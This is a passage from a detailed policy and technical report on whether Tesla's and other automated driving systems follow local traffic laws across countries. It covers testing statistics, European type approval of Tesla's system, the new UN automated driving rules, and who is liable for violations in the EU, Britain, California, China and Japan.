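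The Joint Research Centre concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing the speed of selected ones. This is a reason to expect little from restricting only Tesla's cars. But variation in speed also falls when faster drivers slow down, so the finding does not imply that Tesla's cars should speed.

Tesla's evidence for Contextual Max Speed comes from 708 randomly selected moments when its European test cars were driving above the detected limit with other vehicles nearby. Tesla excluded slow traffic, which left 680 moments. In 98% of these, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding vehicles, and it never drove faster than the fastest one.

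These figures show that the cars seldom drove faster than the traffic around them. But a car that follows another closely can't go faster than it for long, so some of the agreement between their speeds is unavoidable. Tesla compared the car's speed with that of traffic, not with the legal limit, so a car doing 70 in a 50 zone would pass the comparison if the cars around it were also doing 70. All the cases come from Tesla's engineering fleet, whose drivers may use the settings differently from customers.

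The study also does not support Speed Offset, because Tesla selected cases in which the system itself had raised the maximum speed. Speed Offset let drivers set a margin of 50% over the speed limit before November and now lets them set 10%, even on an empty road at night with no traffic to match.

### Strict compliance, bounded tolerance or the driver's choice

One position is that an automated system should never plan to exceed the limit, because a single software setting can make tens of thousands of cars speed, whereas a human driver affects only one. Carmakers' representatives objected at the UN session that a system may misread a sign or face an ambiguous situation that only the driver can resolve. ETSC responded by proposing that the system keep to the detected limit but let the driver override it with the accelerator. The driver could then immediately correct a false limit of 30 on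 a motorway, but would have to keep pressing the pedal to continue speeding. This addresses the problem of limits detected too low, but not the Brussels problem of limits detected too high.

Strict compliance can also leave a car stuck, for example behind a broken-down vehicle where a solid line prohibits passing. Supporters of strict compliance can accept exceptions already in the law, and legislators can add more. The British exception for passing slow cyclists shows that these can be written precisely enough for a rule monitor to check.

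Bounded tolerance allows small departures from the law when they are safe and serve a purpose. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about such a case. An automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is empty.

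The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about following the law exactly. Suryana and colleagues used their answers to develop a framework that permits limited deviations when strict obedience would undermine important values. The same reasoning would let a car adopt a harmless local custom but reject a dangerous one. The sample was only 12 academics and 6 people from industry, most of them working in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. Their views are evidence of what specialists find reasonable, but people in countries with other customs might accept different deviations.

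A fixed 10% margin over the speed limit is hard to justify by this reasoning, because using it requires no reason. A car could use it on an empty road outside a school, where going faster benefits only the driver. The margin is close to the error in ordinary speedometers, which UN rules allow to show up to 10% plus 4 km/h more than the true speed, so a car that displays 55 km/h may be travelling at 50. But a manufacturer doesn't need the margin to allow for this error, because it can measure the error and correct for it to keep the true speed at the limit. Contextual Max Speed fits the experts' reasoning better in principle, because it responds to the situation, though "other drivers are speeding" is a weak justification near pedestrians.

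Under the third position, the driver chooses and takes responsibility. EU rules on speed assistance, published on EUR-Lex, give this position some legal support. According to these rules, signs may be missing, damaged or confusing, and the driver is always responsible for obeying traffic rules. However, a speed-assistance system helps a person who is already controlling the speed, whereas Tesla's system controls the speed itself and the driver has to notice and correct its errors. Since the November changes, a driver who wants to speed must at least choose to do so on each trip, which answers the complaint that someone could set the margin once and forget it.

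The argument has no similar defense when the car has no driver. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October NHTSA was reviewing a petition accusing Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The allegation may be wrong, but a passenger in the back seat has no duty to watch the speed, so the company that runs an unsupervised car has to decide whether to obey the limit or follow the traffic.

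## Testing compliance in each country

After deciding how a car should behave in a country, the developer has to test whether the car behaves that way. For example, the model must have learned New York City's ban on turning right at a red light. It must apply that rule at a real junction, even in heavy rain or when the driver behind honks. It must also not apply another place's rule there, such as New Jersey's, which permits the turn.

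A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. In Jian and colleagues' study, for example, a language model was better at recalling the text of Chinese law than at applying it. GeoDrive-Bench mainly tests knowledge, because the models it evaluates answer questions and do not drive.

### Scenarios drawn from each traffic code

A developer can write at least two test scenes for each rule in a traffic code, one where the rule applies and a similar one where it does not. For the Massachusetts rule on school buses, one scene would have a stopped bus with flashing lights on an undivided road, and the other would have the same bus on the far side of a divided road, where the state manual lets drivers pass. Testing both scenes would catch a model that always stops for buses as well as one that never does.

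The number of scenes is a poor measure of how many legal situations they test. Jian and colleagues divided their Chinese scenarios into 104,608 short segments, but these contained only 896 distinct combinations of legally relevant features, an average of about 117 segments per combination.

These suites miss any rule that their writers left out or misread. They also become less informative if developers train on them, so an independent tester should keep some scenes secret.

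### Matched tests

A matched test runs the same scene twice and changes only the jurisdiction given to the model. Suppose a developer runs 100 scenes in which the car could turn right on red, first with the location set to New Jersey, where the turn is legal, and then to New York City, where it is not. A model that always turns breaks the law in 100 of the 200 runs. A model that always waits breaks no law, but the test shows that the location controls a model's behaviour only if the model turns in the New Jersey runs and waits in the New York City runs.

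Matched tests are therefore most useful where one country requires what another forbids. When motorway traffic slows, a car in the left lane should move left if the location is set to Germany. If the location is set to the United States and an ambulance is approaching from behind, the car should move right. The AnyD test that paired one image with two cities was a step in this direction, but it compared only the network's attention, not its planned paths.

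If a test changes only the country setting given to the model, the setting can contradict the camera images. The model has probably never been trained on American signs with the country set to Britain, so a mistake in that test may not predict a mistake in Britain. A simulator can replace the signs and move traffic to the other side of the road, but then the test changes more than the jurisdiction. Developers also need to test drives that cross into another jurisdiction and later return, because a model that uses recent video could keep driving as it did in the previous jurisdiction for a while.

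### Closed-loop simulation

Open-loop tests, which use recorded images, can make some rules look easier to follow than they are. In a recording of a driver stopping at a stop sign, the car is already slowing down, so the model only has to continue braking. In a closed-loop simulation, the simulated car follows the model's plan and the simulator generates the resulting images, so the model has to start braking by itself.

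Simulation can also produce situations that are rare on the road. A developer can generate thousands of German emergency corridors, with different gaps between cars and different weather, and have a rule monitor check every path. The results depend on how realistic the simulated road users are, including whether they follow local customs. If the developer uses the same formal rules for training and testing, and those rules omit an exception, the model can learn the wrong behaviour and still pass the test. It is safer for separate teams to write the training and test rules.

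In the Chinese competition that Jian and colleagues monitored, real cars drove on roads among virtual road users. A monitor in each car's boot received the paths of the car and the virtual road users around it. Such a test is safe even when a car fails to yield, but it shows little about whether the car's cameras would detect a real pedestrian.

### Supervised road driving

Tesla has published unusually detailed results from European roads. Between June and November 2025, its drivers completed 611 runs on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Every traffic light, crossing or other listed feature on a route counted as a test, which made more than 230,000 tests in total. The car failed a test if the safety driver had to take over to keep it safe or to prevent an offence.

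The car failed about 1% of all tests, but the rate varied widely by type. It failed 2.5% of traffic light tests (846 of 34,024), and about 7% of both stop sign tests (191 of 2,707) and tests of staying out of bus lanes (95 of 1,329). It passed all 1,181 tests of yielding to trams. Tesla reports no safety-critical events on these routes.

Takeovers are an imperfect count of offences, because some safety drivers may have intervened when the car would have obeyed the law anyway, and others may have missed offences. For example, a driver who doesn't notice that the car failed to give way to someone on the right will record a pass. Running a rule monitor on the recordings would give a second count that does not depend on the driver's attention or knowledge of local law.

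Tesla says it did not train the system on any of these routes, so the results should not benefit from the memorization of places, which Poh and colleagues found in other models. But the company drove the Barcelona route 184 times, which gives better evidence about that route than about the rest of Spain. Tesla notes that the routes are not meant to be statistically representative.

Repeated runs are still useful, because a car can pass a junction many times before it fails there. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) describes a drive of more than 1,000 miles by the American firm AMCI Testing. The firm's drivers had to intervene over 75 times, or about once every 13 miles, and Full Self-Driving sometimes failed in a situation it had already handled dozens of times. Tesla has released many versions since then, so the rate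 is out of date.

### Retesting after updates

Because retraining changes shared weights, the developer has to repeat these tests in every country where the cars will run the new version.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same scenes saves some of this work. If their manoeuvres differ in only 40 of 10,000 recorded scenes, experts can review just those 40. The comparison misses changes in behaviour outside the recorded scenes. It also misses changes in the law, because it shows no difference when both versions still drive at the old speed limit.

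Testers should also record which version each result applies to. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for the vehicle software, driving software and map versions in use at the time of each suspected violation. It also asked for a list of all related changes, including those planned for the next 120 days. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a later clean record is due to a better model, a corrected map or luck.

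### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a car breaks a certain rule with probability *p* each time the rule applies. If the encounters are independent, the probability of no violations in *n* encounters is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a driving model breaks a rule with probability *p* in each encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* encounters is about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* encounters without a violation, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation.

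If each of the 13 kinds of situation in GeoDrive-Bench counts as one rule, testing every rule separately in each of the six countries would take 13 × 6 × 30,000 = 2.34 million clean encounters. Each of the 78 results would still have a 5% risk of being a wrong pass. Keeping the risk of any wrong pass to 5% overall would take about 73,500 clean encounters per result, or 5.7 million in total.

A single violation raises the requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 47,400. Even a system with a true violation rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a violation. A developer that restarts the count after each violation would eventually pass by luck, so the tester should fix the number of encounters in advance.

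The time needed to collect 30,000 encounters depends on how often the situation occurs. A taxi that reaches 25 relevant red lights a day would need 1,200 days, so a fleet of 100 could finish in 12. If a car on German motorways had to help form an emergency corridor once a month, it would need 2,500 years. Simulation is the only practical way to produce that many emergency-corridor encounters, and the result is then only as reliable as the simulator.

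Repeated visits to one junction are not fully independent. A common approximation for the effective number of encounters is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of tests at each place and ρ is the correlation between results at the same place. With 100 tests at each of 300 junctions and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 tests give about as much information as 2,750 independent tests. If none of them found a violation, they would show that the violation rate is below about 1 in 900.

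The same problem affects Tesla's clean record with trams. If the 1,181 tests were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.25% with 95% confidence. But the route for which Tesla lists daytime tram tests seems to have only seven places for them, which its cars passed repeatedly, so the failure rate on other streets could be higher.

Showing that a system is bad takes far fewer tests. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports further results from Johanna.be's road test in Belgium. The group tested Tesla's system on six cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists, and the system displayed the wrong speed limit on all six. If these streets were a random sample, this would show with 95% confidence that the system gets the limit wrong on more than 60% of Belgian cycle streets.

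### Pooling results across countries

Pooling results from several countries makes these numbers easier to reach. Pooling is reasonable when the rule is the same in substance, the relevant signs and signals look alike, and the cars run the same software with the same settings. Evidence that a car stops for a plain red light in France can support the same claim for Spain, but French evidence is irrelevant to Melbourne's hook turn. Evidence from the American version of Tesla's system can't simply be added to European results, because the Dutch authority found that the two versions were not comparable.

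The tester should also check whether the results are similar enough to combine. Tesla publishes its daytime results in six lists, apparently one per city, without naming the cities. Four of the lists include tests of whether the car stays out of bus lanes.

| Unnamed route | Bus-lane tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 252 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 114 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 190 | 3 | 1.6% |
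| D | 291 | 58 | 19.9% |
| All four | 847 | 61 | 7.2% |

Route D accounts for 58 of the 61 failures, so the pooled rate of 7.2% does not describe any of the four routes. Route A had no failures, but would have had about 18 at the pooled rate. A regulator in city D who saw only the pooled figure would underestimate the local failure rate by almost two thirds.

Route D's totals suggest 97 runs past the same three bus lanes, so one badly marked lane could have caused most of the failures. Even the separate figure therefore does not establish that the system had not learned a local rule. The developer would need to test other bus lanes in the same city to find out.

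Pooling results across countries is especially likely to hide failures in countries with little testing. Of the 994,000 miles that Tesla drove with its system in Europe before approval, about 40,000, or 4%, were in Finland. If 4% of the encounters where a rule applied were also in Finland, a car that broke the rule there once in 400 encounters would add only 1 in 10,000 to the average European violation rate. This supports Traficom's approach, which is to assess the system's safety specifically in Finnish conditions.

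A pooled record with no violations has a similar weakness. With 5,000 clean encounters in each of six countries, the average violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, but each country's own results show only that its rate is below about 1 in 1,700. Statistical models can combine the pooled and national results, giving each country some credit for good results elsewhere. When no country has any violations, however, the amount of credit depends mostly on how different the statistician assumes the countries to be, and there is not enough information in the data to test that assumption.

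Tesla also uses North American crash rates to support its case in Europe. On main roads other than motorways, cars using its system in North America had 0.144 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.252 for Teslas driven manually in Europe with active safety features. On motorways the two rates were almost identical. Skill at avoiding collisions may transfer between continents, although the software, roads and traffic differ. But the comparison is not evidence that the car follows local rules, such as giving way to the right at an unmarked German junction.

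### Separating local ignorance from general error

Violations on public roads also provide evidence, but their causes differ. If a car breaks a local rule by doing something that is legal where it was trained, it may not have learned the rule. Running a plain red light is a more general failure, because cars must stop for one everywhere. Investigators can distinguish these cases better if they know what the system detected and what it planned. If it recognised a sign and still planned an illegal manoeuvre, it probably had the rule wrong. More training on the law may not help if it never detected the sign.

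NHTSA asked Tesla for this kind of record, requesting a timeline for each suspected crash that started 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline was to include how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were accurate, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do.

**China.** There is much less evidence on Tesla's launch in early 2025. Jian and colleagues, citing news reports from that March, link the trial to repeated violations of lane-use rules and traffic signals, which exposed drivers to penalty points and possible licence suspension. They do not count the violations or list any fines. The lane violations may well involve local rules. In January 2025, Elon Musk had told investors that Chinese bus lanes were one of the biggest difficulties for the system, because cars may use them only at certain hours.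 The signal violations are harder to classify. Running a red light is an error in any country, but some Chinese junctions have a marked area that drivers turning left may enter before their own light turns green, and a mistake there could come from the system not having learned the rule.

**Denmark.** In June 2026, the motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the behaviour of Tesla's system, according to ETSC (2026), which does not describe the error. The same week, FDM criticised a mistake in a Tesla promotional video, which may or may not be the same error. *Musk-bommert i København* (Fruergaard, 2026) reports that the car passed a "no right turn" sign and a "no entry" sign in central Copenhagen, then turned into a street that the city had closed to cars and drove over a bicycle symbol on the road. FDM's head of policy asked what else the system might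 miss if it could overlook such a clear sign.

Unfamiliarity with Danish law probably doesn't explain the error, because both signs mean the same thing across Europe. The car may have failed to detect the signs or followed a route from a map that did not show the closure. Tests of sign detection and of outdated maps would be more likely to reveal the fault than questions about the Danish traffic code. B.T.'s *FDM* (2026) reports that FDM also asked the authorities to monitor crashes involving the system. However, a crash count would not include an illegal turn that harms nobody.

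The mistakes on Belgian cycle streets are a better candidate for errors caused by not knowing a local rule. The supervising driver had to abort several of the car's attempts to overtake cyclists there, which Belgium does not allow. Germany also has cycle streets, but drivers allowed into them may overtake if they leave enough room, so a car that had learned the German rule would make this mistake in Belgium. Landymore quotes the group's conclusion that the system "neither recognizes nor appropriately responds to" the special rules of these streets. The test does not show whether the system failed to recognise the streets or did not know the rule.

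**United States.** Tesla's home market provides the clearest evidence of general errors. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes an investigation, opened on 7 October 2025, into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 reports, which include 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Eighteen complaints and one media report concern cars that failed to stop properly or stay stopped at a red light, or that misread the signal. In six further cases, a car entered a junction on red and then crashed. Other reports describe cars entering oncoming lanes or going straight from a turn-only lane.

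In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely before driving on. This is correct at a stop sign and, in most of the United States, for a right turn on red. The model may have applied a lawful pattern in the wrong situation, which would mean that a rule can carry over between junctions as well as between countries. Another possible explanation is that it misread the signal.

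Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there. Having no further incidents at that junction would not show that the car now behaves correctly at similar junctions elsewhere.

The reports also can't show how often the system breaks the law, because many violations go unreported and some reports may describe the same event. By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports that companies must file after certain crashes, and four media reports. It asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with the system on, which would help investigators calculate a violation rate. Electrek reported that in March 2026 NHTSA moved a separate investigation of the system's performance in poor visibility to a more advanced stage, while the traffic-violation investigation continued. On 30 June, ETSC described the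 red-light investigation as still under way.

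## Approving one system for many countries

In Europe and Japan, even a company whose driving system has tested well needs type approval before it can sell the system. Type approval is an authority's certificate that a vehicle or system meets the technical rules. Countries often accept each other's certificates, so one authority's decision can open dozens of markets. But each country still has its own traffic law. A Dutch certificate may allow a company to sell a system in Germany, but the system must follow German rules on giving way when it drives there.

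Approving brakes and headlamps once for every country causes little trouble, because a car that stops within 40 metres on a Dutch test track will stop within about 40 metres on a similar road in Portugal. Approving a driving model this way is harder, because a car could legally overtake a cyclist on a German cycle street and break the law by doing the same on a Belgian one.

The United States does not approve vehicles before sale. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) adds that the federal standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, and argues that one-time approval suits software badly because updates keep changing how the car behaves. Tesla's European system, for example, gained new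 limits on speeding between April and November, whereas a part such as a brake stays the same after approval.

### The exemption for Tesla

Manufacturers can already get approval in Europe for driver assistance that steers while the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and for hands-free systems on motorways. Tesla wanted permission for more. The five exemptions from UN Regulation 171 that Tesla requested would allow the following:

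1. On motorways, the system may start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself and need not ask the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can watch the driver.
2. The same applies on all other roads.
3. The system may start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver for not paying attention.
4. The car may corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. The system may raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the detected limit.

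Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, provides a route for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe and as clean as the rules require. The procedure has several steps:

1. A national authority examines the evidence and can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. RDW did this for Tesla on 10 April 2026.
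2. Other member states may recognise that approval without waiting for the EU.
3. The national authority asks the European Commission to authorise the approval for the whole bloc.
4. Representatives of the member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
5. After a yes vote, the approval can apply in every member state, including those that voted against it.

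RDW points out that Ford used Article 39 to get its hands-free motorway system approved. Tesla's application is much broader because it also covers city streets and country roads, where traffic rules vary more between countries.

A yes vote would also require the Commission, under Article 40 of the same law, to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology.

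The road-safety organisation ETSC objects to this chain of consequences in its letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). ETSC argues that a vote on one company's product becomes a major decision about the future of assisted driving, made in closed meetings where outside groups have no formal chance to comment. Britain and Japan had recently suggested pausing work on the UN rules for such systems, and ETSC wanted the pause so that researchers could collect evidence from European roads.

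The criticism of the procedure is fair, though the committee is under some political control. Its members represent governments, and the Dutch minister responsible for RDW explained the approval to parliament in June. But a parliament cannot question a decision properly without seeing the evidence, and much of it remains confidential.

### Rules written for separate functions

Traficom's technical reason for some of the exemptions is that existing law "does not fully apply to an end-to-end system" that works as one unit rather than as several parallel functions.

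Older driver-assistance packages have separate functions for keeping the car in its lane, changing lanes and controlling speed. Regulators can set conditions for each function, and an inspector can test each one separately. An end-to-end model outputs only a path. A lane change is a path that ends in the next lane, so there may be no separate lane-change function to approve or switch off. If a rule forbids starting a lane change while the driver is looking away, the developer has to train the network to obey it or add a check that rejects lane-change paths at those moments.

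Tesla goes too far when it makes the broader claim that its network is incompatible with traditional regulations based on fixed rules because it plans by "continuous probabilistic optimization". All five exemptions concern what the car may do or what the driver must do, and an inspector can measure most of that without knowing how the software works. For example, Tesla's evidence on the cornering limit uses a threshold of 3 metres per second squared, which a car at 50 km/h reaches on a bend with a radius of about 64 metres. An accelerometer gives the same reading whether a neural network or a person is steering.

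The limits that Tesla added in November, on speeding and on hands-free driving, also show that fixed rules can work alongside a learned model.

Traficom's more practical worry is that a hands-free driver who needs to intervene must first reach for the steering wheel, which the system may be turning, while still watching the traffic. Some Tesla models have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip. The agency also questioned how well the cameras would work when the car overtakes on Finnish highways, where bends and hills can hide oncoming cars. These concerns matter for traffic law as well as safety, because the driver is responsible for any offence.

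### The Dutch evidence

RDW examined Tesla's system for more than 18 months before approving it. Its own testing included over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. It says its staff compared test cars with the system to recent Teslas without it, checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

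In April, RDW wrote that the system was safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In June, it wrote that the system was "at least as safe". The weaker statement would be enough for Article 39, which requires only an equivalent level of safety.

The distance driven before approval was too short to compare crash rates directly. Tesla reports no collisions caused by the system in 793,000 miles driven by its engineering fleet in eight European countries. At the rate Tesla gives for manually driven cars on European main roads, ordinary drivers would have averaged 0.2 major collisions over that distance, which means they would have had none about four times out of five.

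The later figure of 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents" could be stronger evidence. At the same rate, ordinary drivers would have had about four major collisions over that distance, or fewer if much of it was on motorways. No major collisions would be encouraging, but RDW does not define "relevant incident". If the term covers only crashes that the system caused, the figure is not comparable with the estimate for ordinary drivers. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, so RDW should have better data than it has published.

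One of the nine questions ETSC sent RDW was whether anyone had tested the system in other member states, and how RDW had verified that it would be equally safe across the EU. RDW's June statement mentions driving in Europe but does not name the countries. Tesla's published tests on fixed routes took place in six cities, each in a different member state, which leaves 21 states without a route. RDW says manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information during an approval, so it cannot always disclose the details. This may justify withholding source code or designs, but a list of the countries and traffic rules covered by the tests would reveal much less about how the product works.

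Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons, which separate motorways from other roads, do not adjust for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. If drivers switch the system on mainly in easy conditions, it will look safer than it is. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not proof of cause and effect.

The third exemption concerns lane changes made soon after the system has warned an inattentive driver. Tesla examined 513 million lane changes in North America and found that only 2.5% came within seven seconds after such a warning, but that is still almost 13 million. A low collision rate across all lane changes does not establish that these were safe. The cars also used the North American driver-monitoring system, so the result may not carry over to Europe.

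None of this shows that RDW was wrong to approve the system, but it does limit what the approval means for traffic law. RDW assessed whether the system, with an attentive driver, was at least as safe as the existing rules require. Article 39 did not require RDW to certify that the car can follow the priority rules of 27 countries, and RDW did not do so.

### The vote planned for 15 December

As of 6 December 2026, the committee has not voted, though Traficom had expected a decision in October. The Reuters report *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026) says two earlier meetings ended without a vote and the next one moved from 1 to 15 December.

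*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the agenda lists a possible vote for the first time. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. According to Jakobi, the Commission wrote in a letter that all the parties considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. Tesla had already made several changes, including warning inattentive drivers sooner.

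Twelve states, most recently Italy, have recognised the Dutch approval. If they all vote yes and France follows through on its announced support, the total would be 13, two short of the minimum. The population requirement may be harder to meet, because most of the twelve have small populations. Germany, with about 19% of the EU's population, has not recognised the approval. Tesla has since met both of Germany's stated conditions, but that does not guarantee Germany's vote.

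A rejection would also end the national approvals, after six months according to Jakobi. Dutch drivers who have used the system since April would then lose it because of a vote in Brussels. If the vote passed, a country such as Sweden would have to admit the system even if it had voted no.

National governments would keep some influence after a yes vote. Claims Journal reports that the French transport ministry has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and respond quickly to feedback from drivers there. Each country would also continue to enforce its own traffic law against drivers. If the software misreads a French sign, the French police can fine the person behind the wheel, while RDW in the Netherlands remains the authority that approved the software.

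### The UN regulation on automated driving

When a car drives without supervision, no attentive driver can correct its mistakes about local law, so regulators require the automated system itself to obey the rules. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a comparison of European rules, defines such a system as one that is "independently capable of complying with traffic regulations".

The same duty is now part of an international standard. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations in Geneva adopted its first global rules for automated driving. Their requirements include that the system "comply with traffic laws" and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

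Under the regulation, which prescribes few fixed tests, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about the system. One claim about traffic law might be that the car gives way correctly at unmarked German junctions, with evidence from simulations, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer also needs an audited process for managing safety, and once its cars are on sale, it must keep monitoring them and reporting incidents.

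The forum held two votes because two international agreements govern vehicle rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains how they differ. The 62 parties to a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one of them can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the draft rules under the 1998 agreement leave countries some freedom to fit them into their own legal systems.

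The version with mutual recognition, draft Regulation 185, is not yet final. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation would be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties, meaning at least 13, object. That many objections seem unlikely, since the parties that voted in June were unanimous. An individual country can still decline to apply the regulation.

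Under mutual recognition, the authority that approves a car may lack expertise in the traffic rules where the car is sold. If Japan approved a car for sale in Germany, Japanese officials might have to judge whether it forms an emergency corridor correctly on a German motorway. Session records accompanying UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) show that Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that receive an approved car. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. The German authority would know the local rule best, but the regulation would not require it to have the skills to check the evidence that the car follows it.

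The guidance could reduce this problem by requiring separate evidence for each country where the car will operate. China's proposed wording in UNECE's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) points in this direction. It suggests that an automated car should follow the same traffic rules as human drivers in the country of operation, so a car approved under Japanese law would still have to satisfy German law in Germany.

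The carmakers' international association welcomed the UN rules but asked for more harmonised national rules on the use of automated driving. A shared technical standard does not cover questions of use, such as whom the police should contact after an illegal turn.

### Who answers for a violation

Countries answer that question differently. Every row of the table except the first covers driverless cars. The last column shows who must keep the driving software in line with the law, though some of these rules only imply who that is.

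| Place | Who answers for a driving offence | Who must keep up with changes in the law |
|---|---|---|
| EU, driver assistance | The driver | The driver, who depends on the manufacturer's updates |
| Germany | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor, each for their own duties | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Britain, once the 2024 Act fully applies | The authorised company behind the system | The same company |
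| California | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Shenzhen, China | The vehicle's owner or manager | In practice, the developer |
| Japan | The operator that holds the permit | The operator, with the developer |

**European Union.** *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles. It covers the vehicle's technology and leaves member states to regulate its use in traffic, so the rules on responsibility may change when an approved vehicle crosses a border. Under Germany's 2021 law, the manufacturer must show that the car can obey traffic rules by itself. The keeper must maintain the car and appoint a technical supervisor, who can switch off the automated system remotely. State authorities also approve the area where the car may operate, so local officials can examine local conditions. This division of duties works for maintenance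 and supervision, but it is less clear whom to penalise if a well-maintained car misreads a sign while the supervisor does everything correctly.

**Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the clearest answer. A company must take responsibility for each system as its "authorised self-driving entity". While an authorised system is driving, a person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, but can be for offences such as failing to insure it. If there is nobody to take over, a licensed operator has further duties. Regulators can fine the authorised company, order it to fix a fault or withdraw the authorisation.

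Under the Act, a car drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This standard suits a learned model, because no one can prove that such a model will never break a rule, but the Act does not specify how low the risk must be. The company must also ensure that the car continues to meet this standard after authorisation. If Parliament banned a common manoeuvre and the software kept performing it, the car's risk of an infraction would rise as soon as the ban took effect.

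Much of this system is not yet in operation. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape technical approval in Britain and the Act to govern authorisation, licensing and supervision. The government still has to write secondary legislation for each of these.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. A state law in force since 1 July 2026 partly closes this gap by letting officers send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no automatic fine, but it gives the Department of Motor Vehicles a record of the offence, and the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. For a large company, the threat to its permit probably matters more than a traffic fine.

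California also explicitly requires a manufacturer seeking a permit to certify that its car is designed to obey the state's vehicle code and local regulations, except where breaking a rule protects people, and to supply updates when those rules change. These rules include city ordinances, so a company serving the whole state has to follow the decisions of hundreds of local councils.

In China, responsibility for a traffic offence depends partly on local law. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, the police penalise the driver if the car has one and the owner or manager if it doesn't. The owner may then have to recover the cost from the developer whose software caused the offence.

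China's authorities have done more than most to turn traffic law into a test. A research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the traffic police, divided driving into 12 core tasks and wrote 398 criteria for judging whether an automated car obeys the rules. Inspectors check cars against these criteria in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads, and China is using the method in its pilot programme for Level 3 cars. Involving the ministry that enforces the law should reduce disagreement about what a rule means, but the institute has to revise its criteria whenever the law changes. The test covers only Chinese law, so a manufacturer cannot use it to show compliance in Dubai or Zagreb.

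China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems with more detailed requirements than the UN standard, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A car that meets the UN standard may therefore still need changes before it can be sold in China.

**Japan.** Since April 2023, a company has needed a permit to run a driverless service. The prefecture's public safety commission, which also oversees the local police, issues the permit and can suspend or revoke it if the company breaks the rules. The company must appoint a person to monitor the service, usually remotely. In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat remains the legal driver and must be ready to take over. Japan belongs to the 1958 agreement, so it might have to accept a car approved in Europe, but a company would still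 need the local permit to run that car as a driverless taxi.

### When the law changes after approval

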